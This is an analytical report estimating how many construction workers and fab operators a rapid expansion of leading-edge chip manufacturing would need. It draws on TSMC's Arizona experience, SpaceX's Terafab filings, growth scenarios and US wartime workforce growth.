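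TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in July 2026 that yields at the first Arizona fab were "as good as" those at the company's flagship fab in Taiwan, according to The Korea Times. This is the company's own assessment, but it suggests that a mixed staff can match an experienced one about five years after the first recruits started.

TSMC expects the American share to grow as it adds fabs. Shilov points out that the growth may not be steady, because the second and third fabs will use newer processes and somewhat different tools. The people who know those tools are again in Taiwan, so the company may want to send another group. Huang said that starting production with the newest technologies takes such close cooperation between research and operations that "it has to be in Taiwan", and that TSMC considers moving a process abroad only once it is stable.

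This is a problem for a takeoff-scale expansion, in which companies would want the newest process in many places at once. TSMC's experienced engineers would have to start new fabs abroad while also staffing the 13 fabs and packaging plants that Huang says the company is building in Taiwan over the next several years. A module that copies a stable process is much easier to staff. If labor is scarce, a company might get more chips by repeating a slightly older design than by waiting for enough people who know the latest one.

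### The jobs promised for Terafab

SpaceX plans to build Musk's Terafab in Grimes County, Texas, to make and package logic and memory chips at one site. In August 2026 the state announced that the first phase would cost more than $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs, including engineers, technicians and plant operators (Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026)). Those jobs are still a promise, and in December the company's permits were still under review, according to KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance*.

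The site lies in two school districts, Anderson-Shiro and Iola, and SpaceX applied for tax reductions in both. The Anderson-Shiro filings list 617 permanent jobs and about $10.37 billion of investment in the first phase, according to a KBTX television report quoted by a user called "benchmark" on the TexAgs forum. The job count is about a fifth of the 3,000, but it leaves out Iola.

SpaceX most likely assumed 1,000 permanent jobs for the whole first phase and divided them between the districts in proportion to investment. The $10.37 billion is 61.7% of the $16.8 billion announced for the phase, and 617 is 61.7% of 1,000. This is an inference from a secondhand report, but the match is probably not a coincidence. If the inference is right, the governor's number is about three times the one in the filings.

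Neither number has much legal force. The state's minimum for the tax reduction is only ten jobs, according to the Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026), so SpaceX had no need to list a high figure. The agreements were already active in August, according to *SpaceX Terafab representatives answer questions at Grimes County Commissioners Court* (Graves, 2026). The governor's announcement also includes a performance-based grant of $30 million. That is $10,000 per promised job but less than 0.2% of the planned investment, so losing it would hardly change how many people SpaceX hires.

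The two figures may also count different jobs. The project includes chip design, packaging, system assembly and a power supply, and the 3,000 could include people in all of these. Tom Johnson, who heads the regional development group, says the numbers depend on the phase and the type of job, according to the City of College Station's *The real numbers behind Terafab's job promises*.

TSMC's experience provides a rough check. If a leading-edge logic fab costs $25 billion to $35 billion, $16.8 billion would pay for about half to two-thirds of a module. With 1,500 shared staff and another 1,500 for each full module, the first phase would need about 2,200 to 2,500 people. A thousand looks too few for a new site, unless suppliers do much of the work or the first phase is mostly an unfinished building. Three thousand is possible if that figure includes packaging and the other activities.

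Finding experienced people may be harder than reaching either total. TSMC could send recruits to Tainan and bring a thousand employees from Taiwan, but SpaceX has no comparable fab. Intel has joined the project and could train some of the staff in its fabs. SpaceX could also hire from TSMC, Samsung or Micron, which would help Terafab, but those companies would then need to replace the people they lost.

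## How much new capacity the fast-growth scenarios call for

Fast-growth scenarios call for roughly 40 to 400 new leading-edge modules, and the world has the equivalent of about 44 today. The range is wide partly because the scenarios usually give growth in computing power, dollars or watts rather than fabs, and the assumptions needed to convert those figures into modules can change the answer several-fold. Terafab is the only announced project with a goal on this scale, but SpaceX's filings describe something far smaller.

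### The growth already planned

SEMI forecast in June 2025 that capacity for chips at 7 nanometers and below would grow from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028. (The nanometer label refers to a process generation, and smaller numbers are newer.) That is about 14% a year, which doubles capacity in a little over five years. At this rate, capacity in 2026 is about 1.1 million wafers a month, or 44 modules of 25,000 each, and the industry adds five or six modules a year.

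The forecast may already be too low. It predates TSMC's latest plans for Arizona and Taiwan, though many of those plants will open after 2028.

The growth rate also depends on what counts as leading-edge. For 2 nanometers and below, SEMI expected capacity to rise from under 200,000 wafers a month in 2025 to over 500,000 in 2028, or by more than a third each year. The percentage is high because a new process starts from almost nothing. But the number of modules matters more for labor than the percentage does, and this increase is only about 12 modules in three years, well within the five or six a year in the broader forecast.

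Doubling today's capacity would take another 44 modules. For comparison, Tom's Hardware estimates that TSMC operates 35 to 50 modules for 300 mm wafers, including those for older processes, and that it built them over several decades.

### Why ten times the computing power does not take ten times the fabs

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projects that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. Better chips contribute about 1.35-fold a year, and increased production about 1.65-fold. At 1.65-fold a year, chip production almost quadruples in under three years.

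Nearly all of this growth has to come from fabs that already existed or were under construction when the forecast appeared, because a US fab takes about 38 months to reach its first wafers. They can supply it because AI chips used only a small share of leading-edge wafers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the share below 10% in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Raising the share from 10% to 40% would quadruple AI chip production without new fabs, but it would leave fewer wafers for makers of phones and PCs.

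Chipmakers can only do this once. At a share of 40%, they can gain at most another factor of 2.5, and they would have to stop making everything else. Epoch AI, a research institute, also pointed out in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production more tightly than wafers for logic chips did. So computing power could grow very fast until about 2028 with few new fabs beyond those already planned, but growth at the same pace after that would need many more.

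### Scenarios that count fabs

Aschenbrenner writes that TSMC would need dozens of new fabs, each starting 100,000 wafers a month, to make hundreds of millions of AI processors (GPUs) a year by the end of the decade. Two dozen such fabs would equal 96 modules.

Whether he is right depends on how many dies, the individual chips cut from a wafer, each GPU contains. A wafer yields perhaps 43 working dies of the largest size. At one die per GPU, 300 million GPUs would take about 7 million wafers a year, which six of his fabs could process. Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra has four dies per GPU, so 300 million of those would take about 23 fabs. "Dozens" of fabs is therefore about right for the newest designs but several times too high for the GPUs of 2024.

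The New York Times reported in September 2024 that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had discussed a plan with TSMC for 36 chip plants and additional data centers, at a cost of $7 trillion. If each plant is one module, the plan would less than double the world's leading-edge capacity. If each is a site with 100,000 WSPM, the plan comes to 144 modules and would more than quadruple that capacity.

None of these plans relies on robots to build the fabs. Robots appear later in AI 2027 and in Aschenbrenner's essay, once AI systems have overtaken human researchers. Scenarios with robots usually describe growth of the whole industrial economy rather than a number of fabs, so this report represents them with a tenfold rise in capacity. Starting from 44 modules, that means 396 more.

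### A terawatt of chips a year

In March 2026 Musk announced that Terafab would make enough chips each year to consume one terawatt of power. The fabs would have to sustain that output year after year. Power is an odd unit for a chip factory's output, because chips that draw more power meet the goal with fewer wafers.

The investment research firm Bernstein estimated how many wafers the terawatt goal would require, starting from the power draw of Nvidia's server racks and the number of chips in each. According to Tom's Hardware, it arrived at 22.4 million wafers a year for GPUs, 2.7 million for general-purpose processors and 15.8 million for high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory dies that sit beside a GPU. The total is 40.9 million. Bernstein assumed that a fab starts 50,000 wafers a month, or 600,000 a year. At that rate the goal should take about 68 fabs, but Bernstein's published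 range is 142 to 358.

The upper end makes sense if the memory figure is monthly rather than annual. Twelve times 15.824 million is 189.9 million memory wafers a year. Adding 25.1 million logic wafers gives 215 million, and dividing by 600,000 gives 358.

The design of the racks also suggests that 15.8 million wafers is a monthly figure. A Rubin Ultra rack draws about 600 kilowatts and holds 576 GPU dies, so a terawatt would take 1.67 million racks and 960 million GPU dies. Every four GPU dies share a package with 16 memory stacks. If each stack is 16 dies high, that makes about 61 billion memory dies. To get them from 15.8 million wafers, each wafer would have to yield almost 3,900, but only about 500 fit. At 15.8 million wafers a month, or 190 million a year, each would have to yield about 320, which is plausible. Someone at Bernstein or Tom's Hardware most likely labeled the monthly figure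 as annual.

The lower end is harder to explain. At Bernstein's assumed $35 billion per fab, 142 fabs cost $4.97 trillion, which matches its total of about $5 trillion. Those fabs would start 85 million wafers a year. If the number of logic wafers is the same as in the upper case, that leaves 60 million for memory, about a third as many as in the upper case. Bernstein may have assumed a system with less memory per GPU, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

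The correction makes memory a much larger part of the project. Tom's Hardware calculates that nine memory fabs, each with 150,000 wafer starts per month, would be enough, or at least 12 if only 70% of the output is usable. Producing 190 million wafers a year would take about 105 such fabs. The three big memory makers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, have only about three dozen modules between them.

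For logic, Tom's Hardware uses a module that starts 20,000 wafers a month, which is more realistic than Bernstein's 50,000. It divides 25.1 million wafers by 240,000 a year to get 105 modules, then multiplies by 1.2 to allow for a yield of 80%, which gives 126. It should have divided by 0.8, which gives 131.

But the allowance for yield probably counts defective chips twice. About 62 GPU dies of the size Bernstein assumed fit on a wafer. Getting 960 million working dies from 22.4 million wafers means that about 43 per wafer work, a yield of about 70%, so Bernstein's wafer count already allows for defects.

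This leaves 105 modules of 20,000 WSPM, or 84 of this report's standard size of 25,000 WSPM. Their combined capacity is 2.1 million wafers a month, nearly twice the world's present leading-edge total. It is also 1.7 times TSMC's wafer shipments in 2025, a record year, counting wafers made on older processes too.

The estimate of 84 could still be off by a third or so in either direction:

- With modules of 30,000 WSPM, the number falls to 70.
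- If Terafab, as a newcomer, got only half of its dies to work, it would need about 115.
- Nvidia's older Blackwell racks draw less power per die, so with chips like those a terawatt would take about 28 million GPU wafers instead of 22.4 million.

All of these figures assume that the fabs run at full capacity without interruption, which no fab does.

### What SpaceX has filed for

The Texas filings describe up to four phases in Grimes County. SpaceX's *Project Description* gives a total investment of $55 billion to $119 billion and mentions potential for much more later, without a schedule. Each filing covers only one school district's part of a phase. For phase 2, the Texas Comptroller lists about $23.8 billion in the Anderson-Shiro district and $14.8 billion in Iola, for a total of about $38.6 billion.

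| Phase | Construction | Investment | Basis for the investment figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2026 to 2028 | $16.8 billion | state announcement |
| 2 | 2029 to 2031 | $38.6 billion | sum of two filings |
| 3 | probably 2032 to 2034 | about $38.6 billion | one filing; second district assumed equal to phase 2 |
| 4 | 2035 to 2036 | about $25 billion | estimate from cost tables |

The Texas Comptroller gives the dates for phases 1 and 4, and the dates for phase 3 are the years in between. The subsidiary that applied, Terafab AI, expects to spend $23.8 billion on phase 3 in Anderson-Shiro, the same as on phase 2. The construction and equipment costs in the Iola filing imply about $9.7 billion there for phase 4. If Iola's share is 38%, as in phase 2, the whole phase comes to about $25 billion. The four phases then add up to $119 billion, the top of SpaceX's range, so the estimates are probably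 close.

The first two phases total $55.4 billion. This fits the account of the consultancy Strategic Partnerships, which describes a $55 billion initial buildout followed by expansion to $119 billion.

The phase 2 filing for Anderson-Shiro lists 617 permanent jobs, as the phase 1 filing reportedly did, and the phase 4 filing for Iola lists 383. The two numbers add up to 1,000, which supports the earlier inference that SpaceX assumed 1,000 jobs for phase 1. SpaceX apparently used the same total for phases whose costs differ by more than a factor of two, so the figure looks like a placeholder rather than a staffing plan.

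At $25 billion to $35 billion per module, $119 billion would pay for about four modules, which together could start 1.2 million wafers a year. That is about 5% of the logic wafers needed for a terawatt. The real share would be lower, because the same budget also has to cover memory, packaging and a power supply.

SpaceX has not committed even to these four phases. It writes that each phase could make chips on its own and that it would decide on further phases only after completing the one before. It had good reason to file for all four at once, because the tax agreements are valuable even if it later builds less. The two school districts approved eight agreements in July 2026, and Strategic Partnerships puts the estimated tax benefit at $1.66 billion.

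The filings are better evidence than Musk's announcement of what SpaceX expects to build. They describe a large but ordinary chip project, roughly the size of TSMC's first four fabs in Arizona and spread over eleven years. Nobody has published a plan for building the terawatt, but it is still a useful case because it shows what one very ambitious customer would like to have.

### How the deadline changes the cases

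The speed of an expansion depends on how long it takes as well as how many modules it adds. If the industry took ten years to add the 84 modules for a terawatt, capacity would double every six and a half years, which is slower than in SEMI's forecast. Growth of 14% a year would add about 119 modules over the same ten years. The terawatt is extreme because a single newcomer would build all of it, and because Musk wants it within several years.

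Short deadlines also force companies to start modules closer together. At the American pace of 38 months per module, a module has to be started within the first 22 months to be running within five years. In the five-year tenfold case, the industry would have to start all 396 modules in that window, and for more than a year it would be working on all of them at once. At the Taiwanese pace of 20 months, the window is 40 months. Doubling capacity in three years isn't possible at the American pace unless many of the modules are already under construction.

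The money and machines for such cases may not exist either, but the table doesn't account for that. It includes only logic modules, so memory fabs and packaging plants would be additional. Every case except SEMI's forecast starts from 44 modules in 2026. The deadlines are illustrative because the scenarios rarely give exact ones.

| Case | Modules added | Years allowed | Modules per year | Implied doubling time |
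|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMI forecast, 2024 to 2028 | 22 | 4 | 5.5 | 5.3 years |
| Terawatt, slow | 84 | 10 | 8 | 6.5 years |
| Doubling | 44 | 3 | 15 | 3 years |
| Terawatt, fast | 84 | 5 | 17 | 3.2 years |
| Tenfold, slow | 396 | 10 | 40 | 3 years |
| Tenfold, fast | 396 | 5 | 79 | 1.5 years |

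## What the expansion would demand in workers

If the chip industry stopped growing, it would still need operators to run its fabs but hardly any builders to construct new ones. At the growth SEMI forecasts for leading-edge capacity, about 14% a year, operators outnumber builders. If capacity doubled every year, the industry would need about a million builders, ten times the number of operators.

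### From a growth rate to a crew

Suppose K modules are running today and each new one takes T years to build. Any module that will open within the next T years must already be under construction, and work on any that will open later hasn't begun. So the modules under construction today are the ones the industry will add over the next T years.

If capacity grows at a steady rate g, K modules become K × e^(gT) after T years. Subtracting the K that already exist leaves

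**modules under construction = K(e^(gT) − 1)**

The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so it is 0.131 for growth of 14% a year and 0.693 for a yearly doubling. Over three years, e^(gT) is easier to calculate as the growth factor cubed, 1.14³ or 2³. The number of builders is the number of modules under construction times the average crew size. The operating staff is K times the staff per module.

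A worked example needs four inputs, and all of them are illustrative:

- **K = 50 modules.** This is a round number near the estimate of 44 for the leading edge in 2026.
- **T = 3 years.** VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, found that 635 new fabs worldwide took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. American fabs of the 2010s took 918 days, or two and a half years. A leading-edge module is harder to build than most of these.
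- **An average crew of 3,000.** Over three years that makes 9,000 worker-years per module, which is optimistic, since the central estimate is 12,000.
- **An operating staff of 2,000.** This matches TSMC's plan for its first three Arizona fabs, and the company's total payroll is a rough check on it. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC had 83,825 full-time employees at the end of 2024, or 1,700 to 2,400 for each of its 35 to 50 modules, including researchers and head office.

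If capacity grows 14% a year, it multiplies by 1.48 in three years (1.14³). About 24 modules are under construction, employing 72,000 builders, and the operating staff grows from 100,000 to 148,000 over the three years. If capacity doubles every year, it multiplies by eight over the same period. In that case, 350 modules are under construction, employing 1.05 million builders, and the operating staff has to grow to 800,000.

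Growing seven times as fast takes almost fifteen times as many builders, because they are always building capacity for three years ahead. With these inputs, builders outnumber operators once growth exceeds about 19% a year.

### Where the industry stands in 2026

TSMC alone already has about as many projects under way as the formula gives for the whole leading edge. IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026) counts 25 fabs and packaging plants being built in 2026, 13 of them in Taiwan. Xataka's *La IA desborda a TSMC* counts 19, with 13 in Taiwan and six abroad. Both counts include plants that the formula leaves out, such as packaging plants and a fab for older processes in Dresden, but 24 modules still looks low for the whole world.

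The likely reason is that the industry is now growing faster than 14%. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC is increasing its combined capacity for 3- and 5-nanometer chips by 25% a year between 2022 and 2027. At that rate the formula gives 48 modules under construction and 143,000 builders.

TSMC's expansion is less sudden than it sounds, though. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, contrasted the 25 plants with a historical pace of five or six a year, and IntelliNews reports this as expanding five times faster than usual. But the 25 are all the plants under construction, not the number added in a year. If each takes three years to build, adding five or six a year already means having 15 to 18 under construction, so 25 is about one and a half times the usual number. Tom's Hardware compares annual rates, reporting that TSMC now builds or converts nine fab phases a year, up from an average of four.

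Nobody in the industry seems to be planning for capacity to double every year. In the formula, the number of modules added each year grows as fast as capacity, so spending on tools would also have to double every year. SEMI (2026) expects spending on equipment for all 300 mm fabs to rise from $133 billion in 2026 to $172 billion in 2029, about 9% a year.

Construction workers are already hard to find. TSMC's Wendell Huang told Reuters that "the number of construction workers available" was a physical constraint in Arizona. According to Xataka, Hou called finding skilled construction workers TSMC's biggest challenge in both Taiwan and the United States.

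### Builders first, operators later

The formula applies to an industry that has been growing at a steady rate for some time. A sudden acceleration is different because the modules that will open in the next three years are already under construction, and nobody can add to them. If an industry growing at 14% a year decides in year 0 to double its capacity every year as soon as it can, the first doubling takes place between years 3 and 4.

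| Year | Modules running | Modules under construction | Builders | Operating staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 24 | 72,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 57 | 91 | 270,000 | 114,000 |
| 2 | 65 | 231 | 690,000 | 130,000 |
| 3 | 74 | 519 | 1.6 million | 148,000 |
| 4 | 148 | 1,037 | 3.1 million | 296,000 |

In the first three years, the number of builders grows more than twentyfold, while the number of people running fabs grows by half. A shortage of builders would therefore appear years before a shortage of operators, and before the expansion produced any extra chips.

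The table somewhat overstates the first year because it counts an average crew for every module from the first day, while real crews start small. Suppose a module has 1,500 builders in its first year, 4,500 in its second and 3,000 in its third, still averaging 3,000. Year 1 then needs about 175,000 builders instead of 270,000. In the steady case with 350 modules under construction, the total falls from 1.05 million to 900,000, because 200 of the modules are in their first year and only 50 are in their third.

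This affects which trades run short. In a fast expansion, most projects are still at the earthmoving and concrete stage, so the industry has a year or two to train the scarce pipefitters and tool installers. It would have to use that time, because the number of modules ready for tool installation would then double every year too.

Operators follow, but companies have to hire them before a fab opens, as TSMC did in Arizona. Hiring early costs little when growth is slow. If companies hire everyone a year ahead, an industry with 50 modules and 14% growth has 114,000 people on the payroll instead of 100,000. If capacity is doubling every year, it has 200,000, half of them hired for fabs that haven't opened. New hires also need to train in fabs that are already running. If each running module can train 320 people a year and each new one needs 1,000 people trained this way, existing fabs can support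 growth of about 32% a year. Faster growth would need shorter training or more trainees per mentor.

Companies also have to replace people who leave. McKinsey's *New tactics for new talent closing US semiconductor labor gaps* notes that a forecast of up to 48,000 new jobs in US fabs leaves out a likely rise in attrition. If 10% of operators leave each year (an assumed rate), an industry with 100,000 operators growing at 14% a year has to hire about 25,000 people to fill 14,000 new posts. If it doubled in a year, it would have to hire about 114,000 to fill 100,000. Turnover is a large part of the hiring problem today, but it would be a small part in a takeoff-scale expansion.

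### What changes the number of builders

It is easy to change the build time in this formula without adjusting the crew size to match. If a module takes 20 months to build instead of three years, the number under construction during annual doubling falls from 350 to 109. Keeping the crew at 3,000 gives 326,000 builders, but that assumes each module takes 5,000 worker-years instead of 9,000. If the labor per module stays the same, the average crew has to grow to 5,400, and the total is about 590,000.

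That is still a large saving, and it comes purely from timing. With a shorter build, the industry starts each module later, so at any moment it is building toward the capacity needed in 20 months instead of the larger capacity needed in three years. When growth is slow, those two capacities differ little, and the saving nearly disappears.

| Assumption | Builders at 14% a year | Builders if capacity doubles every year |
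|---|---|---|
| Worked example: 3 years, 9,000 worker-years | 72,000 | 1.05 million |
| 20-month build, same labor | 66,000 | 590,000 |
| 38-month build, same labor | 73,000 | 1.13 million |
| Smaller crew: 3 years, 8,000 worker-years | 64,000 | 930,000 |
| Central estimate of labor: 3 years, 12,000 worker-years | 96,000 | 1.4 million |
| Modules twice as large | 58,000 | 840,000 |
| Favorable: 20 months, 8,000 worker-years | 59,000 | 520,000 |
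| Difficult: 38 months, 18,000 worker-years | 146,000 | 2.3 million |

The row for larger modules assumes that doubling a module's size raises its labor by about 60%, because the structure and main utilities don't double. It also assumes that the build still takes three years. VerWey's data partly support keeping the build time the same, since fabs that started 100,000 or more wafers a month (perhaps counted in 8-inch equivalents) took between 655 and 731 days on average, depending on the region, about the same as fabs in general. But a larger module also needs more workers in one place, and a small city may not have them.

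The effect of learning from repeated builds is harder to quantify. In VerWey's figures, average build times in China fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, while the total number of fabs built there since 1990 rose from 89 to 184. That is roughly a 10% reduction for one doubling of the total. In the United States, the number of new fabs per decade fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s, and the average build time rose 38%. Taiwan built about the same number each decade, and its build times rose and then fell.

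These figures measure time rather than labor, and VerWey attributes part of the American slowdown to permits. Still, practice probably saves labor. Semiconductor Digest reports that Exyte's Blaschitz said Taiwanese construction drawings omit half of what Western ones contain, because the builders there don't need it.

If each doubling of capacity cut the labor per module by 10%, the number of builders would grow by 80% a year instead of 100%. After three years of annual doubling, the industry would employ 6.1 million builders instead of 8.4 million. No plausible rate of learning would offset growth this fast. Learning also depends on experienced crews, and McKinsey points out that the United States had gone more than 20 years without building fabs on a large scale, which left few builders with any experience to pass on.

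### The scenarios in workers

The same model applies to the scenarios that end at a fixed capacity. If the expansion stops at a deadline, the last module has to start T years before it, and the number of modules under construction peaks then. The table uses three-year builds and starts from 44 modules in 2026, except for the SEMI forecast, which starts from 34 in 2024.

| Case | Modules under construction at the start | At the peak | Builders at the peak, average crew of 3,000 | Builders at the peak, average crew of 4,000 | Operating staff at the end |
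|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMI forecast, 2024 to 2028 | 15 | 17 | 52,000 | 70,000 | 112,000 |
| Terawatt in 10 years | 17 | 35 | 105,000 | 140,000 | 256,000 |
| Doubling in 3 years | 44 | 44 | 132,000 | 176,000 | 176,000 |
| Terawatt in 5 years | 40 | 61 | 182,000 | 242,000 | 256,000 |
| Tenfold in 10 years | 44 | 219 | 660,000 | 880,000 | 880,000 |
| Tenfold in 5 years | 131 | 329 | 990,000 | 1.3 million | 880,000 |

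The column for a crew of 4,000 is the better guide because it corresponds to the central estimate of 12,000 worker-years. All of these figures are averages over a project's life, and the workforce would be larger if many modules reached their busiest months at the same time.

A shorter deadline raises the peak number of builders but not the final number of operators. A terawatt's worth of logic fabs would need 256,000 operators whether the expansion took five years or ten, but finishing in five would take over 70% more builders at the peak. Companies would also have less time to find the operators. In the five-year tenfold case, they would add about 325,000 operators in the last year alone, almost four times as many as run leading-edge fabs today.

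Several rows start with more modules under construction than there really are. At 14% growth, 44 running modules imply about 21 under construction, less than half of what the three-year doubling needs at the start. The five-year tenfold case needs 131. Starting from 21, builders would have to begin the other 375 within two years and then work on about 380 at once. That would take 1.15 million people with the smaller crew and 1.5 million with the larger one.

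### Terafab's workforce

Tom's Hardware estimates that a Terafab producing a terawatt of chips a year would need more than 150 fab modules, hundreds of thousands of construction workers and over 300,000 skilled employees. The construction estimate is reasonable, since 150 modules at 9,000 worker-years each would take 1.35 million worker-years, an average of 270,000 people over five years or 135,000 over ten.

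The estimate of 300,000 employees doesn't follow from its own inputs. Tom's Hardware assumes 1,500 people per module, which comes to 225,000 for 150 modules. The other 75,000 could work in packaging plants, and would be enough to staff 50 of them at 1,500 people each. Tom's Hardware says Terafab would need tens or even hundreds of these plants. Alternatively, the estimate may assume 200 modules, which would employ 300,000 people at the same rate.

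Memory is a larger problem. With the corrected wafer figure for memory, Terafab needs about 84 logic modules and 105 very large memory fabs, compared with Tom's Hardware's count of 126 logic modules and 12 memory fabs. CSET's *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High-Skilled Foreign Talent* puts the staff of a logic fab at 3,000 and that of a fab for DRAM, the usual kind of computer memory, at 6,000. Terafab would employ about 800,000 people if each logic module needed 2,000 and each memory fab needed CSET's 6,000. This total is very rough because CSET's memory fab may not be the same size as these. But 300,000 is more likely too low than too high, and even that is more than three times TSMC's entire staff.

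Fox 26 Houston's *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas* gives the planned size of SpaceX's actual building as 100 million square feet, about as much as 83 of Micron's New York fabs. That floor area is much closer to what the terawatt would require than the 3,000 promised jobs or the budget are.

### What the multiplication leaves out

These totals cover only the crews and staff of leading-edge logic modules, apart from Terafab's memory fabs. Other fabs are mostly simpler but draw on the same trades. SEMI forecasts that capacity for all 300 mm wafers will grow by 7% a year to 11.1 million a month in 2028, which implies an increase of about 2.6 million over four years. Leading-edge logic accounts for only 550,000 of that increase. A very profitable expansion could hire away the other fabs' crews, so today's pool of experienced fab builders is larger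 than the 72,000 in the worked example suggests.

Each packaging plant needs less labor than a logic fab. A packaging phase costs about a tenth as much as a logic fab. If labor is proportional to cost, a phase takes about 1,000 worker-years, and a hundred phases would take as much labor as eight to eleven logic modules. Packaging may need more labor than this estimate, because its tools are cheaper and the building makes up more of the cost. Packaging is also growing faster than wafer production. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the method that joins AI processors to their memory, is growing by 80% a year.

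Suppliers have to grow along with the fabs. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026) reports that TSMC hopes its Taiwanese suppliers of chemicals and equipment will follow it to the United States. Each would need builders for its plant and then people to run it. Companies that make production tools would also need many more employees.

Power may be the largest omission. VerWey notes that a leading-edge fab can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes. Terafab will have its own natural gas generators, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). But the chips will use far more power than the fabs. Except where they replace older chips, a terawatt of new chips each year needs a terawatt of new power supply and the data centers to hold them. Suppose a gigawatt of generators and data centers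 takes 1,000 worker-years to build, which is probably too low. Adding a terawatt each year would then take a million worker-years annually, compared with a one-time total of about 760,000 worker-years for the 84 logic modules.

These projects compete with fabs for electricians in particular, as Yue notes in an article for SEMI. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, which models demand for skilled trades in the United States through 2030, finds that demand jumps suddenly even in conservative scenarios of AI adoption. The main electricians' union wants to bring more than 100,000 people into the trade for AI data centers alone. In an explosive expansion, fabs might therefore get only a minority of the new electricians.

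The builders would also need housing. A large project can have about 10,000 workers on site per day, according to Yue, and McKinsey notes that building temporary housing for them widens the labor gap further. If half of 1.05 million builders moved for the work, and each place in a prefabricated camp took 200 hours to build (also an assumption), housing them would take about 52,000 worker-years. That adds only about 5% to one year's labor, but the camps have to be ready before the crews arrive.

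Finally, the formula gives zero builders when growth stops, and far fewer builders even if growth only slows. After three years of annual doubling, the industry in the worked example has 400 modules. If growth then slowed to 14% a year, the industry would need about 580,000 builders, only about half as many as it needed when it had 50 modules.

Converting old fabs to newer processes would employ few of the others. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC reuses 85% to 90% of its tools when it converts a 5-nanometer fab to 3 nanometers. If reconnecting the other 10% to 15% took 125 worker-years per module, and each of the 400 modules was converted every three years, the work would employ about 17,000 people.

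Becoming a fully trained electrician or pipefitter takes four or five years, so a trainee has little reason to specialize in fabs if the boom might be over by then, unless the skill is useful elsewhere or the pay makes up for the risk. In the five-year tenfold case, construction of the last module starts after only two years, so the earthmoving crews would be looking for other work before most of the new fabs had opened.

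## How fast wartime programs enlarged skilled workforces

The fastest well-documented growth of large skilled workforces took place in American war industries between 1940 and 1943. Shipyards more than doubled their workforce in each of two successive years, and aircraft plants did so in each of three. Growth slowed sharply in 1943, when both industries were struggling to find workers.

In the worked example, the number of builders also has to double every year once growth is steady. But the wartime yards and plants grew this fast largely by avoiding the need for fully trained workers. Some fab work doesn't allow that, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

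### Growth year by year

US shipyards employed 137,200 people in January 1940 and 1,722,500 at the peak in December 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* (1945). Employment grew 12.6-fold in just under four years. These figures include naval yards and repair work as well as merchant shipbuilding. The bulletin's tables put employment in December 1941 at 556,100, and its text says employment doubled over the next eight months. The text gives the December 1941 figure as 656,000, but this is probably a misprint, since 556,100 fits the doubling.

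The aircraft industry grew even more. Levenson (1944), in *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry*, put its employment at no more than 100,000 in January 1940 and about 2.1 million in late 1943. Levenson had to estimate how many worked for subcontractors and parts suppliers, many of which had made something else before the war. These workers were about a third of the 1943 total. The figures for the main contractors are more reliable because those companies reported their own staff. Their employment grew from 77,600 to 1.33 million, or about 17-fold. Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945) implies a 40-fold increase for the industry, from under 50,000 to over 2 million, but the lower figure covers only wage earners and the higher one appears to cover all employees.

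The yearly multiples in the table come from the monthly employment figures in the two government bulletins. The 1940 column runs from January to December, and the others from one December to the next.

| Workforce | January 1940 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | December 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shipyards | 137,200 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1,722,500 |
| Pacific coast shipyards | 18,400 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 580,700 |
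| Airframe plants, main contractors | 59,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 922,900 |
| Aircraft engine plants, main contractors | 16,000 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 333,000 |

The country's civilian labor force was about 55 million at the time. At their peaks, shipyards employed about 3% of it and the aircraft industry almost 4%.

Shipyard employment grew much faster in some places than in the industry as a whole. Panama City, Florida, had about 100 shipyard workers in June 1942 and 10,400 nine months later, almost as many people as TSMC had on its Arizona site in 2023. In the area around Portland, Oregon, shipyard employment rose from 19,300 to 125,000 in two years.

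The Manhattan Project's growth is harder to express as a multiple because the project started with almost no workers. By the usual figures, it employed about 125,000 people in mid-1944, roughly two-thirds of them in construction. The plutonium site at Hanford, Washington, then had about 45,000 construction workers, little more than a year after building began. Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, employed even more people at its peak in 1945. But the project took only about 0.2% of the U.S. labor force, and many of its welders, pipefitters and electricians had learned their trades elsewhere. It is therefore better evidence of how quickly a top-priority project can recruit skilled workers than of how quickly a country can train them.

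### Where the workers came from

The large reserve of unemployed people left by the Depression helped the wartime expansion get started, but most of the growth came after that reserve had largely run out. The reserve is the usual explanation for the growth, and by the standard count about eight million Americans were out of work in 1940. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023), a study of wartime aircraft plants, puts the economy close to full employment by the time the United States entered the war in December 1941. By then, shipyards had added only about a quarter of the workers they would gain between January 1940 and the peak, and the main aircraft contractors had added 28% of theirs.

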